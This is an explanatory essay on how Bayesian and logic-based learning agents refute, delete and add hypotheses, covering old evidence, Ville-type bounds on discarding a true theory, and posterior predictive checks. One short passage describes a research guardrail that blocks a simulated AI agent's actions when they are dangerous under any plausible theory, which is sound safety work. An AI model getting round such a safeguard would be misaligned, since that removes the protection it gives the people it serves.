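# How Formal Learning Agents Refute, Remove and Introduce Hypotheses

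## Why can a Bayesian agent not simply add or delete a theory?

In Bayesian epistemology, an agent's degree of belief in each claim is a probability between 0 and 1, which the agent updates by a fixed rule when it gets new evidence. In the standard form of the framework, the agent starts with a list of hypotheses, and everything it learns afterwards shifts probability among them.

Scientists also abandon theories altogether and sometimes propose ones that nobody had considered. Physicists in 1850, for example, had never thought of general relativity, so they could not have judged it improbable. Representing these changes formally is surprisingly hard, and much of the difficulty can be seen in the arithmetic of the rule for handling evidence.

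### The agent and its rule

A hypothesis, in this setting, is a claim that assigns probabilities to possible observations, and "theory" has the same sense. The hypotheses to which an agent assigns probability at a given time form its hypothesis space. They exclude one another and the agent treats the list as complete, so their probabilities sum to 1. A hypothesis has a prior probability before the agent takes some piece of evidence into account and a posterior probability afterwards. Its likelihood is the probability that it gives to the evidence observed. The rule that leads from prior to posterior is conditionalization: the new probability of a hypothesis is its old probability given the evidence. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, Bayes' theorem turns this into

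P_new(H) = P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

where P(E) is the average of the likelihoods of all the hypotheses, weighted by their priors. The version of the rule in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* carries two conditions. E has to be the whole of what the agent has newly learned, and it must have had a probability above zero beforehand.

An agent has two hypotheses about a coin. Either the coin is fair and lands heads with probability 0.5, or it is biased and lands heads with probability 0.8. Each hypothesis has a prior of 0.5. The coin lands heads, which had a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65. The probability that the coin is biased therefore rises to 0.40 / 0.65, or about 0.62, and the probability that it is fair falls to about 0.38. A second head would raise the probability of bias to 0.72, while a tail would lower it to 0.39.

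Bayesian updating is attractive because it requires no judgement once the scientist has fixed the priors. The update rule then determines every later probability, to any number of decimal places. The philosopher of science Strevens (2012), in *Notes on Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, calls this "clockwork Bayesianism".

### Why a newcomer gets nothing

If a hypothesis H has prior probability 0, its posterior is 0 whatever the evidence E, because Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by the likelihood. This argument has a small gap if conditional probability is defined as a ratio, since P(E | H) then has no value when P(H) is 0. *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, a logic thesis by Romanovskiy (2022), gives a proof that avoids the problem. The claim "H and E" entails H, so it can be no more probable than H and must also have probability 0. The posterior is that probability divided by P(E), so it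 is 0 too.

The agent with the coin now thinks of a third hypothesis, that the coin is biased towards tails and lands heads only 20 percent of the time. The probabilities of the two existing hypotheses already sum to 1. Because the three hypotheses are mutually exclusive, their probabilities cannot sum to more than 1. If the agent leaves the first two probabilities unchanged, it must give the third hypothesis a probability of 0, which will stay at 0 however many times the coin lands tails.

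Before the agent thought of a tails-biased coin, its probability function assigned that hypothesis no value, not even zero. Conditionalization computes new values from old ones, and here there is no old value. Aronowitz gives an everyday example in *The Problem of New Theories*. She pictures beliefs as a rectangle of area 1, divided among the possibilities. Evidence cuts away part of it, and she stretches the remainder back to full size. This works well when finding pears in the fridge makes it more likely that her roommate went shopping. But then she notices that the pears have leaves and no stickers, and it occurs to her that a friend who grows pears may have visited. Cutting and stretching the old rectangle cannot create a region for that possibility.

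Probabilities are usually taken to govern which bets an agent will accept. Strevens points out that an agent whose known theories have probabilities summing to 1 should therefore bet, even at very unfavourable odds, that no plausible new theory will turn up. He doubts that any scientist would, at least in most circumstances.

### Refuting, removing and introducing

Dropping a theory can mean refuting it or removing it. An agent refutes a hypothesis when it meets evidence that the hypothesis rules out, or evidence so improbable under the hypothesis that a stated statistical test rejects it. An agent removes a hypothesis when it takes it off the list of hypotheses it computes with, and introduces one when it adds it to that list.

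Conditionalization fully covers refutation in the strict sense. If the list had included a two-headed coin, a single tail would have had likelihood 0 under that hypothesis, and the posterior of that hypothesis would be 0 permanently. Conditionalization covers statistical refutation only in part. Suppose ten tosses give two heads and eight tails. Starting from equal priors, the fair hypothesis is now about 596 times as probable as the heads-biased one, whose probability has fallen to 0.0017. But the rule contains no threshold below which a hypothesis counts as rejected.

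Bayesian updating also has no step for removing a hypothesis. An agent short of memory might want to delete the heads-biased hypothesis when its probability is 0.0017 and rescale the rest. This gives the same probabilities as conditionalizing on "the coin is not heads-biased", although the agent has not learned that. If the agent kept the hypothesis, fourteen heads in a row would make it more probable than the fair one again, but no run of heads can restore it after deletion.

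Bayes' rule cannot introduce a new hypothesis, for the reasons already given. Of the three operations, the standard agent therefore has a full account only of refutation, and only when the hypothesis rules out what was observed.

### Old evidence and new theories

In *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*, Glymour (1980) brought this difficulty into the philosophy of science by observing that scientists often argue for a new theory from facts that everyone already knew. Copernicus drew on observations that went back millennia, and Newton argued for universal gravitation from laws of planetary motion that Kepler had already established. Philosophers call a fact "old evidence" if it was already known when the new hypothesis was formulated.

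The standard example is the orbit of Mercury, whose closest point to the Sun, the perihelion, advances slightly faster than Newtonian gravitation can explain. Urbain Le Verrier computed the discrepancy in the mid-nineteenth century, and Simon Newcomb, using new values for the masses of the planets, got a substantially larger figure around 1890. Both had cut off an infinite series without proving that it converges, so the anomaly could still have been a mathematical error. In 1912 Eric Doolittle reached almost the same value as Newcomb by a method that did not assume convergence. Three years later Einstein showed that his new theory, general relativity, accounted for the anomaly. Other physicists found this argument very persuasive, and Glymour conjectures that without it the British would not have mounted their eclipse expedition of 1919.

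A Bayesian agent in 1915 should have shrugged. Let T be general relativity and e the advance of the perihelion. The agent already knows e, so P(e) = 1, and for the same reason P(e | T) = 1. Then

P(T | e) = P(T) × P(e | T) / P(e) = P(T) × 1 / 1 = P(T)

and the anomaly gives the theory no support at all. Retreating from certainty to near-certainty hardly helps. If T entails e and the agent had given e a probability of 0.99, a prior of 0.10 for T would rise to 0.101.

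One repair replaces the agent's actual probability for e with the one it would have had if it did not yet know e. This is easy for a coin toss, where the right number is the probability just before the toss. There is no such moment for the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, because belief in it grew over decades, and Glymour saw no principled way to choose which year's probability a physicist should use. Replacing the probability for e while leaving the agent's other probabilities unchanged also tends to violate the laws of probability.

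Glymour was more sympathetic to the suggestion that physicists learned a logical fact in 1915, that the theory entails the anomaly, and that this discovery confirmed the theory. But he thought the link between theory and evidence was richer than entailment. The suggestion also requires an agent that can be unsure about logic, whereas the axioms of probability give every logical truth a probability of 1. Strevens notes a further problem when someone builds a theory specifically to predict e. The entailment is already old evidence by the time the theory is finished, yet the successful prediction still seems to give the theory some support.

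Some Bayesians deny that old evidence poses a problem. Jefferys says in *Bayesians Can Learn from Old Data* that Glymour's argument rests on an elementary error. His seems to be a minority view, since Eva and Hartmann (2019) report in *On the Origins of Old Evidence* that many philosophers still count the problem among the most serious threats to the foundations of Bayesian philosophy of science.

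The dispute over old evidence assumes that the new theory already has a prior probability for the evidence to change. If the theory has probability 0, or no probability at all, the value of P(e) makes no difference. Glymour treated the two problems as one, the "old evidence/new theory problem", and concentrated on the evidence. John Earman gave more attention to the problem of new theories in *Bayes or Bust?* (1992). Aronowitz reads him as arguing that a Bayesian agent can be guaranteed to converge to the truth only if it starts with a massive amount of knowledge that it did not acquire rationally. Earman also considered restricting Bayesian rules to what Thomas Kuhn called normal science, the long periods in which researchers work within an accepted framework. The arrival of a new theory would then count as one of Kuhn's occasional revolutions, when the rules don't apply. Earman objected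 that new theories arrive all the time, so revolutions would come "with monotonous frequency" and the rules would govern very little science.

### Two readings of the ideal agent

A defender can reply that the standard agent is an idealization, and that an ideal agent is never surprised because it has considered every possible theory in advance, including those that nobody will write down for centuries. Strevens thinks this is the fairest description of what the framework assumes. On this view, the framework assumes that new theories never arise, rather than giving a wrong answer about them. Taken literally, this leads to agents that hold every computable hypothesis from the start.

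Glymour anticipated the reply and thought it beside the point. He argued that philosophers wanted the Bayesian agent to explain how good scientists reason, on the assumption that good scientists come close to the ideal, and good scientists encounter new theories. Romanovskiy objects that a theory of rationality should be able to guide people, assess their beliefs, or determine when they deserve blame for them. It can hardly do any of this if it requires people to assign probabilities to theories whose content nobody knows yet, which he calls a kind of foreknowledge. In 1954, Leonard Savage, a leading founder of Bayesian decision theory, had already called it "utterly ridiculous" to expect a person to survey every conceivable policy for a whole life. He recommended that people confine each problem to an artificially "small world" of relevant possibilities.

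On the other reading, the agent has considered only some theories. This is far more realistic, but the probabilities of those theories already sum to one, which leaves none for a new theory. Maher (1995), in *Probabilities for new theories*, argues that Bayesian theory can handle theories not previously considered. He lists future theories in advance, identifying each by its place in the order in which people will formulate them. This is similar to reserving some probability for "none of the above".

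An agent with a short list of hypotheses can also become almost certain of a false one before any new theory occurs to it. Statisticians call a learning problem realizable when the hypothesis space contains the true hypothesis, and call the space misspecified when it does not. Suppose the coin lands heads 20 percent of the time, but the agent has only the fair and heads-biased hypotheses. After the ten tosses with two heads, it is 99.8 percent sure that the coin is fair, although the missing tails-biased hypothesis makes that sequence almost seven times as probable as the fair one does. After a hundred tosses with twenty heads, the factor is about 235 million, and the agent is even more confident that the coin is fair. Posterior probabilities depend only on how the listed hypotheses compare with one another, so the probability of one can approach certainty even when all of them are false.

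Such an agent can start again with a longer list of hypotheses, choose fresh priors and conditionalize on all the evidence it remembers. Romanovskiy traces this approach to Paul Teller in 1975 and, in a more disciplined form, to later work by Strevens. Suppose the agent does this after the ten tosses. If it gives the tails-biased hypothesis a prior of 0.10 and splits the rest evenly between the other two, the posterior of the tails-biased hypothesis is 0.60. With a prior of 0.01, the posterior is 0.12. The agent picks the prior after seeing the data, and the axioms permit either choice. They also permit a hypothesis on which the coin was bound to produce exactly the observed sequence. That hypothesis has a likelihood of 1, which is higher than the likelihood of any hypothesis not built to fit the data.

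So restarting keeps the agent from getting stuck, but it leaves to judgement a decision that the formal procedure was supposed to make. Savage admitted that his small worlds had the same problem. He could formulate no criteria for selecting them and suspected that no criteria could be complete. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, treats this problem as a research question. He asks what principles of rationality should govern how a reasoner formulates new hypotheses and discards old ones when it can hold only finitely many at once.

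## When is a single theory refuted, and when is it safe to remove it?

Few theories are contradicted outright by an observation. Most make some observations improbable, or predict a result only when combined with other assumptions, so the agent has to judge when the evidence against them is strong enough to refute them. Deleting a theory is a further step with its own risk, which has a simple upper bound under certain assumptions.

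### Impossible and merely improbable

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if it can be falsified, and in the 1930s he saw that probability was a serious problem for this view. If a hypothesis gives heads a probability strictly between 0 and 1, every finite sequence of tosses has some positive probability. A run of a thousand heads does not contradict the claim that a coin is fair, because a fair coin tossed for long enough will almost certainly produce one. Repeating the experiment does not help, because many deviant runs can always be treated as one longer deviant run. Only an infinite sequence, which nobody can observe, could contradict the hypothesis.

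Physicists reject probabilistic hypotheses all the same. Popper concluded that they do so by a methodological decision to treat extremely improbable events as if the hypothesis prohibited them. A deviation counts against the hypothesis only if experimenters can reproduce it at will. He also argued that the exact threshold for "extremely improbable" hardly matters when samples are large. If a coin is fair, the proportion of heads in a million tosses lies within 0.0016 of one half with probability 0.999, and within 0.0025 with probability 0.999999. Making the threshold a thousand times stricter therefore widens the range of permitted results by only 0.0009 on each side.

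A low likelihood alone is not enough to refute a hypothesis, because any outcome described in enough detail is improbable under almost any hypothesis (Mayo 2018, *Excursion 2 Tour II, 3rd stop*). For example, any particular sequence of ten fair coin tosses has a probability of 1/1024. A test therefore has to specify a feature of the data, such as the number of heads, and the values that count against the hypothesis. The ten tosses in the earlier example gave two heads and eight tails. A fair coin gives a result at least this lopsided about 11 percent of the time, while a coin that lands heads with probability 0.8 gives two heads or fewer about 8 times in 100,000. A test at the usual 5 percent level therefore rejects the heads-biased hypothesis and keeps the fair one.

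Strict refutation is just as rare outside statistics. Mayo's example is kuru, a fatal brain disease that spread among the Fore people of New Guinea when they ate the brains of dead relatives. Biologists believed that every infectious agent contains nucleic acid, but Stanley Prusiner's preparations of the agent behind such diseases contained protein and no nucleic acid. He first suspected that he had made a mistake, but the anomaly persisted, and experiments eventually transmitted the disease to animals. It is still logically possible that some nucleic acid is involved, but Mayo thinks that defending the old doctrine on those grounds would only have kept researchers from learning about the disease.

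Mayo doubts that a Bayesian agent refutes anything if it only reports probabilities, or only reports that one hypothesis has done better than another. The agent could add a rule, such as counting a hypothesis as false once its posterior is low enough, but then it would need to show that the rule does not often give the wrong answer.

### Refutability as a topological property

Whether data could refute a hypothesis depends on the hypothesis and on what the agent can observe. In the simplest example in *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability* (Genin and Kelly, 2017), a possible world is an infinite sequence of zeros and ones, and a hypothesis is the set of worlds in which it is true. After n observations the agent knows only the first n terms, so its information is the set of all sequences that begin with those terms. The paper calls a hypothesis verifiable if some method that never errs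 settles on it in exactly the worlds where it is true. A hypothesis is refutable if its negation is verifiable.

"A zero will appear at some point" is verifiable, because if it is true, a zero eventually turns up. It is not refutable, because a zero could still follow any finite run of ones. "Every term is a one" is refutable but not verifiable, for the same reasons. "There are infinitely many ones" is neither, because no finite stretch of data settles it.

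In topology, a set of sequences is open if every member has a finite beginning such that all sequences sharing it are also in the set. Genin and Kelly show that the verifiable hypotheses are exactly the open sets, so the refutable ones are the closed sets, the complements of open sets. That is, a hypothesis is refutable when, in every world where it is false, some finite body of data would establish this.

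Many scientific hypotheses combine an open (verifiable) claim with a closed (refutable) one, and are themselves neither open nor closed. *A Topological Learning Theoretic Justification for Bounded Rational Analysis* (Fleig-Goldstein, 2026) gives the example of a law whose graph is a polynomial curve that scientists can measure ever more precisely. "The degree is exactly two" combines "the degree is at least two", which is verifiable, with "the degree is at most two", which is refutable. If it is true, data will eventually establish that the degree is at least two, and from then on the hypothesis is refutable.

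Coin tosses need a different treatment, because a finite sample is logically compatible with every bias strictly between 0 and 1. Genin and Kelly therefore let each world be a probability distribution, and they allow a method to err as long as its chance of error stays below a chosen limit, which can be as small as one likes but not zero. Under mild conditions the verifiable hypotheses are again the open sets, now in a topology where two distributions are close if they give similar probabilities to the same outcomes. "The probability of heads is exactly 0.5" is refutable but not verifiable. If it is false, a suitable series of tests will eventually reject it, and if it is true, the total chance of ever rejecting it stays below the chosen limit. No test can establish it, because a probability of 0.5000001 would produce almost the same data. So an agent can refute the hypotheses that troubled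 Popper if it accepts some chance of being wrong.

None of this limits how long the agent may have to wait for a refutation. *The Combinatorics of Falsification and Hypothesis Testing* (2022) gives the example of the hypothesis that every even-numbered observation is zero. Whatever the agent has seen, some later observation could refute this hypothesis. But if the agent happens to sample a million odd-numbered observations first, none of them can refute it, because the hypothesis allows any pattern of results there. By contrast, the hypothesis that all the ones in a sequence form a single unbroken block allows only 56 of the 1,024 possible patterns in the first ten observations, and that share keeps shrinking as the agent observes more.

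The paper traces the difference to the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a measure from machine learning. A hypothesis's VC dimension is the size of the largest set of observations on which it permits every pattern. The dimension is two for the unbroken block and infinite for the even-numbered zeros. A finite VC dimension limits the share of patterns the hypothesis can allow in a sample of a given size, whichever observations the agent makes.

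### Which assumption failed?

A claim about a coin can make predictions on its own, but a scientific theory usually needs auxiliary assumptions to do so. After the discovery of Uranus in 1781, astronomers found that its orbit did not match the one they had predicted from Newtonian gravitation. Their prediction also assumed that no unknown large planet was pulling on Uranus. In 1845 Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams independently calculated that one more planet would explain the irregularities, and a year later astronomers observed Neptune. The failed prediction had counted against Newton's theory and the auxiliary assumption taken together, and it was the assumption that was false.

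The physicist Pierre Duhem argued that an experiment can show that at least one hypothesis in a group is wrong, but "does not designate which one should be changed". The philosopher W. V. Quine extended this to all beliefs. According to the resulting Duhem–Quine thesis, anyone can protect a favoured theory from refutation by giving up some other belief.

Probability theory offers a way to divide the blame. The psychologist Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, uses a formula from Strevens. Let h be the central theory, a the auxiliary assumption, and d the observation that contradicts them jointly. Suppose that d has likelihood 0 if h and a are both true and likelihood 1 otherwise. Learning d is then the same as learning that h and a are not both true. The prior probability of h without a is P(h) × (1 − P(a | h)), and dividing this by the probability that h and a are not both true gives

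P(h | d) = P(h) × (1 − P(a | h)) / (1 − P(a | h) × P(h))

Suppose an astronomer gives Newton's theory a probability of 0.9 and, independently, gives the auxiliary assumption that there is no other large planet a probability of 0.5. If a prediction that depends on both fails, Newton's theory falls only to 0.82, while the auxiliary falls to 0.09. If the auxiliary had started at 0.95, Newton's theory would have fallen to 0.31 and the auxiliary only to 0.66. Blaming the auxiliary is therefore rational when the theory was much better supported beforehand.

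The formula makes a strong assumption, which Gershman states, that the anomaly was bound to occur if the theory is true and the auxiliary false. But an extra planet of unknown mass and position would not make the observed irregularities certain. If their probability were 0.2 with such a planet and 1 if Newton was wrong, the first astronomer's confidence in Newton's theory would fall to 0.47 rather than 0.82. Gershman argues that people's alternative auxiliaries do tend to be few and to predict the evidence almost with certainty. In one experiment he cites, four-year-olds who saw a cause work only some of the time inferred that something hidden was blocking it. He uses the analysis to explain why human beliefs resist contrary evidence, and leaves open whether it is the right standard for science.

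Le Verrier later took the same approach to Mercury. He explained the planet's anomalous orbit by an undiscovered planet, Vulcan, which several astronomers reported seeing, and he died convinced that it existed. His reasoning was reasonable by the formula, because he had a well-supported theory and an auxiliary that was easy to doubt, and the method had worked before. But the formula also gives the anomaly a likelihood of 1 if Newton's theory is false, as though a rival theory already explained it, and nobody had such a rival until general relativity.

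### The risk of dropping a true theory

Even a strictly refuted theory may be worth keeping. Mayo notes that there is nothing unscientific about using one for prediction, or because nothing better is available. Conversely, an agent short of memory may want to delete a theory that has not been refuted. The agent must therefore decide whether to remove a theory by weighing the computation needed to keep using it against what the agent would lose by removing it if it were true.

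Suppose the agent's rule is to delete any hypothesis whose posterior falls to δ or below. How likely is it ever to delete the true one? Call the true hypothesis T and its prior w, and let "data" stand for everything observed so far. Define

M = P(data) / P(data | T)

where P(data) is, as before, the weighted average over the whole list. Before any observations M is 1. By Bayes' theorem the posterior of T is w / M, so the posterior reaches δ exactly when M reaches w / δ.

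If T is generating the data, M does not grow on average. Each new observation multiplies M by the probability that the agent gave it divided by the probability that T gave it. The average multiplier is the sum of the possible multipliers, each weighted by the probability that T gives to that observation. T's probabilities cancel, leaving the agent's probabilities, which sum to 1, or to less than 1 if T rules out something that the agent considers possible. For example, suppose the agent gives the fair and heads-biased coins a prior of 0.5 each, and the coin is in fact fair. On the first toss, a head multiplies M by 1.3 and a tail multiplies it by 0.7, so the average multiplier is 1.

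M therefore behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 unit and plays fair games without going into debt. Probability theorists call such a process a martingale. In 1939 Jean Ville proved that the chance of its ever reaching K is at most 1/K. If the gambler plans to stop on reaching K, the plan is worth at least K times the chance of success, and no plan made of fair games can be worth more than the 1 unit at the start. Setting K to w / δ gives

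P(the posterior of T ever falls to δ or below, given T) ≤ δ / w

With a prior of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.05, the agent has at most a 10 percent chance of ever dropping the true hypothesis, no matter how long it runs or how often it checks. Mayo asked for this kind of guarantee. *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) proves the underlying result about the ratio of prior to posterior. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proves a version that covers any countable list of theories and allows the observations to depend on one another.

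The bound is slightly generous, because M includes the contribution of T itself. Fowlie (2021), in *Derivation of Kerridge's law*, explains a sharper result that D. Kerridge published in 1963, which compares T only with the false hypotheses:

P(the posterior of T ever falls to δ or below, given T) ≤ (δ / (1 − δ)) × ((1 − w) / w)

This gives 1/19, or about 5.3 percent, in the same example. The actual chance for the fair and heads-biased coins lies between 3.3 and 5.3 percent. The remaining slack comes mostly from overshoot, since a single toss can carry the posterior well past the threshold. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes Ville's inequality as "quite tight" in practice for the same reason.

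When the hypotheses predict clearly different things, an agent can be more cautious about deleting one without needing much more data. If the agent lowers its threshold from 0.05 to 0.001, Kerridge's bound on the risk of deleting a true fair-coin hypothesis falls about fiftyfold, to 0.1 percent. If the coin is in fact heads-biased, the agent then takes about 37 tosses on average to delete the fair-coin hypothesis, instead of about 16.

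These guarantees rest on several assumptions:

- The true hypothesis is on the list with a prior above zero, and it generates the data.
- The agent fixes its priors and its threshold without looking at the data.
- It computes the posterior exactly, over the full original list.

The bound still holds after the agent deletes rivals from the original list, because deleting a rival and rescaling can only raise the posterior of T. But adding hypotheses after seeing the data can break the guarantee. Suppose a fair coin is tossed ten times, and the agent then adds the hypothesis that this exact sequence was bound to occur. If the agent gives it a prior of 0.1 and splits the other 0.9 equally between the fair and heads-biased hypotheses, the posterior of the fair hypothesis is below half a percent for every possible sequence, so the agent is certain to delete the true hypothesis.

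A fixed threshold also works badly for hypotheses that start with a small prior. With w = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 5, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1, and the hypothesis is below the threshold before the first observation. The agent can instead compare each posterior with its own prior. If it drops a hypothesis only when the posterior has fallen to 5 percent of the prior, the chance of ever dropping the true one is at most 5 percent, whatever its prior was.

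Waudby-Smith and Ramdas apply this rule to an urn of 1,000 balls, 650 of them green and 350 red. Each possible number of green balls is a hypothesis, and drawing balls without putting them back gradually eliminates the false ones. In the run they show, 61 draws were enough to eliminate every hypothesis without a green majority. With a poor prior, eliminating false hypotheses takes longer, but the probability of eliminating the true one is still at most 5 percent.

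Bengio and colleagues use a related rule to keep a shortlist of plausible theories. They want a guardrail that blocks an AI system's action if it is too dangerous under any plausible theory. They rank the theories by posterior and keep each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is smaller than ε × w, then with probability at least 1 − ε the true theory stays on the shortlist at all times.

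In the experiment, a simulated agent began with 1,024 equally probable reward patterns and chose among ten actions, any of which could end the episode in an explosion. For 95 percent confidence, α would have to be below about 0.00005. When α was close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every action, and when it was close to 1, the agent often caused an explosion. Keeping enough theories to be safe may therefore leave an agent unable to act. Dropping a theory from the shortlist is less drastic than deleting it, because the full posterior remains in memory and the theory can return to the list.

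### Learners that work by refutation

Some learning systems use strict refutation alone, without probabilities. The simplest is identification by enumeration, which E. Mark Gold studied in 1967 as a model of how a learner could acquire a language. The learner has a fixed, possibly infinite, list of hypotheses and always conjectures the first one that fits all the data so far. If the true hypothesis is tenth on the list, the learner makes at most nine wrong conjectures before reaching it, and never abandons it afterwards. But the learner may never know that its conjecture is true, since for all it knows the next observation could refute it.

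Enumeration works only if data will eventually refute every false hypothesis that comes before the true one. Suppose the true set is the even numbers and the learner sees only examples that belong to it. If "all whole numbers" comes first on the learner's list, no example will ever refute it. Fleig-Goldstein describes the same asymmetry for polynomial laws. If the true law is quadratic, data will refute the linear hypothesis but never the cubic one, so the learner should try lower degrees first. Enumeration is also very slow when the list is long, because each refutation removes only hypotheses that the learner has checked.

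Shapiro's *An Algorithm That Infers Theories from Facts* (1981) presented a faster learner explicitly based on Popper's method of conjectures and refutations. His Model Inference System builds a theory from if-then rules, called clauses, and repairs it one clause at a time. Suppose its theory contains the clauses "X flies if X is a bird" and "X is a bird if X is a penguin". It derives that Pingu the penguin flies, and then learns that he does not. To find the false clause, the system works back through the derivation and asks whether each intermediate conclusion is true. If Pingu is a bird, the clause about flying has a true condition and a false conclusion, so that clause is false. If he were not a bird, the clause about penguins would be false.

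The system removes the false clause. If the remaining theory is too weak to derive some known fact, the system adds refinements of removed clauses, which are more specific versions such as "X flies if X is a bird and X is light". Shapiro proved that the algorithm eventually identifies any model within certain complexity classes. The algorithm avoids Duhem's difficulty because it can ask about every intermediate step, whereas astronomers in 1845 could not look up whether there was another planet.

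Refuting one hypothesis can also eliminate others that the learner has never tried. *Learning programs by learning from failures* (Cropper and Morel, 2020) describes a system called Popper that does this while learning small logic programs from positive and negative examples. Popper generates a program, tests it on the examples, and turns any failure into constraints on what it may generate next. Suppose it is learning what "mother" means from a positive example, "Ann is Tom's mother", and a negative one, "Bob is Tom's mother" (Bob is Tom's father). The program "X is the mother of Y if X is a parent of Y" is too general because it wrongly includes Bob. Popper then rules out, without testing them, all programs that cover everything this one covers, such as the same rule with "or X is an aunt of Y" added, because they would include Bob too.

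The next attempt might be "X is the mother of Y if X is a parent of Y, X is female and X is a doctor". If Ann is not a doctor, this program is too specific, and adding conditions cannot fix that. Popper therefore rules out its specializations. Neither round rules out "X is a parent of Y and X is female". In experiments on toy games, robot strategies and list transformations, Cropper and Morel found that such constraints drastically improved learning, and that Popper could beat existing systems in both accuracy and speed.

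This kind of pruning needs no threshold δ because each removal follows logically from the examples, but it is only as reliable as those examples. If someone had recorded Ann as not being Tom's mother, the correct program would have failed the test, and the learner would have removed it and its generalizations. *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures* (2022) develops Noisy Popper, a variant for data with errors.

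### Withdrawing a belief without replacing it

An agent may also want to stop believing something without concluding that it is false. The standard account is the 1985 theory of belief revision by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, known as AGM. It represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences that includes everything that follows from them. The agent can change the set in three ways. Expansion adds a sentence and its consequences without removing anything. Revision adds a sentence and, where necessary, removes old beliefs to keep the set consistent. Contraction withdraws a sentence without adding anything.

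Contraction may require an agent to give up more than the withdrawn sentence, because the remaining beliefs may still imply it. For example, an astronomer who believes Newton's law and that there is no further planet must give up at least one of these beliefs to withdraw the predicted orbit of Uranus. The AGM postulates require that the contracted set contain no new beliefs, that it no longer imply the withdrawn sentence (unless that is a logical truth), and that restoring the sentence bring back everything lost with it. They do not determine which of the astronomer's two beliefs should go. To choose, the agent needs a ranking of how firmly its beliefs are entrenched, which plays much the same role as the probabilities in Gershman's formula. To revise its beliefs with a new sentence, the agent can then contract by the sentence's negation and expand by the sentence itself.

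Conditionalization fits this scheme quite well. Coussement, De Cooman and De Vos (2025), in *Conditioning Accept-Desirability Models in the Context of AGM-like Belief Change*, treat conditioning as a form of revision and show that, for full conditional probabilities, it satisfies all the AGM revision postulates. A full conditional probability defines P(A | B) even when B has probability 0, so the agent can still revise after an observation it had considered impossible. In their more general setting, which includes imprecise probabilities, two of the postulates can fail.

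Contraction differs from both refutation and removal as defined earlier, because the astronomer who withdraws Newton's law does not come to think it false, and can still state it and believe it again. But belief revision theory works with a fixed language. *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)* (Thielscher and Son, 2026), for instance, fixes the set of basic propositions at the outset and builds every belief, before and after revision, from them. Contracting by Newton's law because of Mercury would have left an astronomer with fewer beliefs about masses, forces and distances, but could not have supplied the idea of curved spacetime.

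## How can an agent tell that all its theories are wrong?

The agent that considered only two hypotheses, a fair coin and a heads-biased one, became almost certain that the coin was fair, although it landed heads 20 percent of the time. Its posterior probabilities could not reveal the mistake, because they sum to 1 however badly both hypotheses predict. The problem is worse for an agent with a single hypothesis, because that hypothesis keeps a probability of 1 until an observation contradicts it outright.

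### Where the posterior goes when every hypothesis is false

The statisticians Gelman and Shalizi (2010) explain in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* that, under fairly mild conditions, the posterior concentrates on whichever listed hypotheses are closest to the true distribution. Distance is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average amount per observation by which the log of the true probability exceeds the log of the probability the hypothesis gave. For the coin that lands heads 20 percent of the time, the divergence is 0.19 for the fair hypothesis and 0.83 for the heads-biased one, so the odds in favour of the fair hypothesis almost double with each toss, on average.

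The hypothesis closest to the truth can still be a bad one, and two can be equally close. Suppose the coin is fair, but the agent's only hypotheses are that it lands heads 20 percent or 80 percent of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of the 80 percent hypothesis by 4, and each tail divides them by 4. Over a long series, heads will sometimes be ahead by five and tails will at other times, so the agent will switch forever between being more than 99.9 percent sure of one false hypothesis and being that sure of the other.

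A Bayesian agent cannot foresee that it will fail to converge on the truth. A theorem of Joseph Doob implies that, under regularity conditions, the agent is certain in advance that it will converge, so it gives probability 0 to the data on which it would fail.

A low value of P(data), the denominator in Bayes' theorem, can be a sign that all the agent's hypotheses are wrong, because P(data) is low when every hypothesis predicts the data badly. But any detailed outcome is improbable, so the agent needs something to compare P(data) with.

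### Checking a model against its own simulations

Gelman and Shalizi recommend a posterior predictive check, which compares the real data with data that the agent's own model, meaning its hypotheses and their prior together, would produce. Suppose an agent starts with equal priors for the hypotheses that a coin is fair and that it is biased towards heads, and the coin then lands heads ten times in a row followed by tails ten times in a row.

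1. The agent conditionalizes as usual. The fair hypothesis now has a probability of 98.9 percent and the heads-biased one 1.1 percent.
2. It chooses a feature of the data to check, such as the number of times the result switches between heads and tails. The real sequence has one switch.
3. It simulates new data. It picks one of the two hypotheses at random according to their posterior probabilities, generates twenty tosses from it and counts the switches, then repeats this many times.
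4. It works out how often the simulated data are at least as extreme as the real data. Only about 26 in 100,000 simulated sequences have one switch or none.

The model has failed the check, although the agent is almost certain of one of its hypotheses. If the agent had checked the number of heads instead, it would have found nothing wrong, since more than half of the simulations have ten heads or fewer. Which check fails therefore helps the agent find the cause. Both hypotheses treat the tosses as independent, as would a hypothesis with any other bias, so the agent should look for a theory in which one toss affects the next, or in which somebody swapped the coin halfway through.

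Gelman and Shalizi regard this as falsification in Popper's sense, because the model implies that certain data are very improbable and those data then appear. The statistician uses conditionalization to fit the model, but not to decide whether it fails the test. Gelman and Shalizi add that every model in social science is false and would fail some check given enough data, so the purpose of checking is to learn how a model fails and whether the fault matters for the question at hand.

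Their best example comes from Gelman's work with the political scientist Gary King on the redrawing of electoral districts in American states. Gelman and King first fitted the usual model, which assumed that redistricting shifts a legislature's partisan bias by a constant amount. A graph of the data showed that this was wrong: past bias predicted future bias much more strongly in states that had not redrawn their districts. In a revised model, redistricting mainly reduced partisan bias rather than helping either party. Gelman and King had not specified any rival model before they saw the graph. Physicists around 1900 likewise knew from Mercury's orbit and several other anomalies that something was wrong with Newtonian physics before they had relativity or quantum mechanics.

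Posterior predictive checks can be weak because the posterior has already adapted to the data it is supposed to explain. For instance, if the agent allowed every possible coin bias, its simulations would roughly reproduce the observed share of heads, whatever that share was. Statisticians disagree about how serious this problem is and how to correct it.

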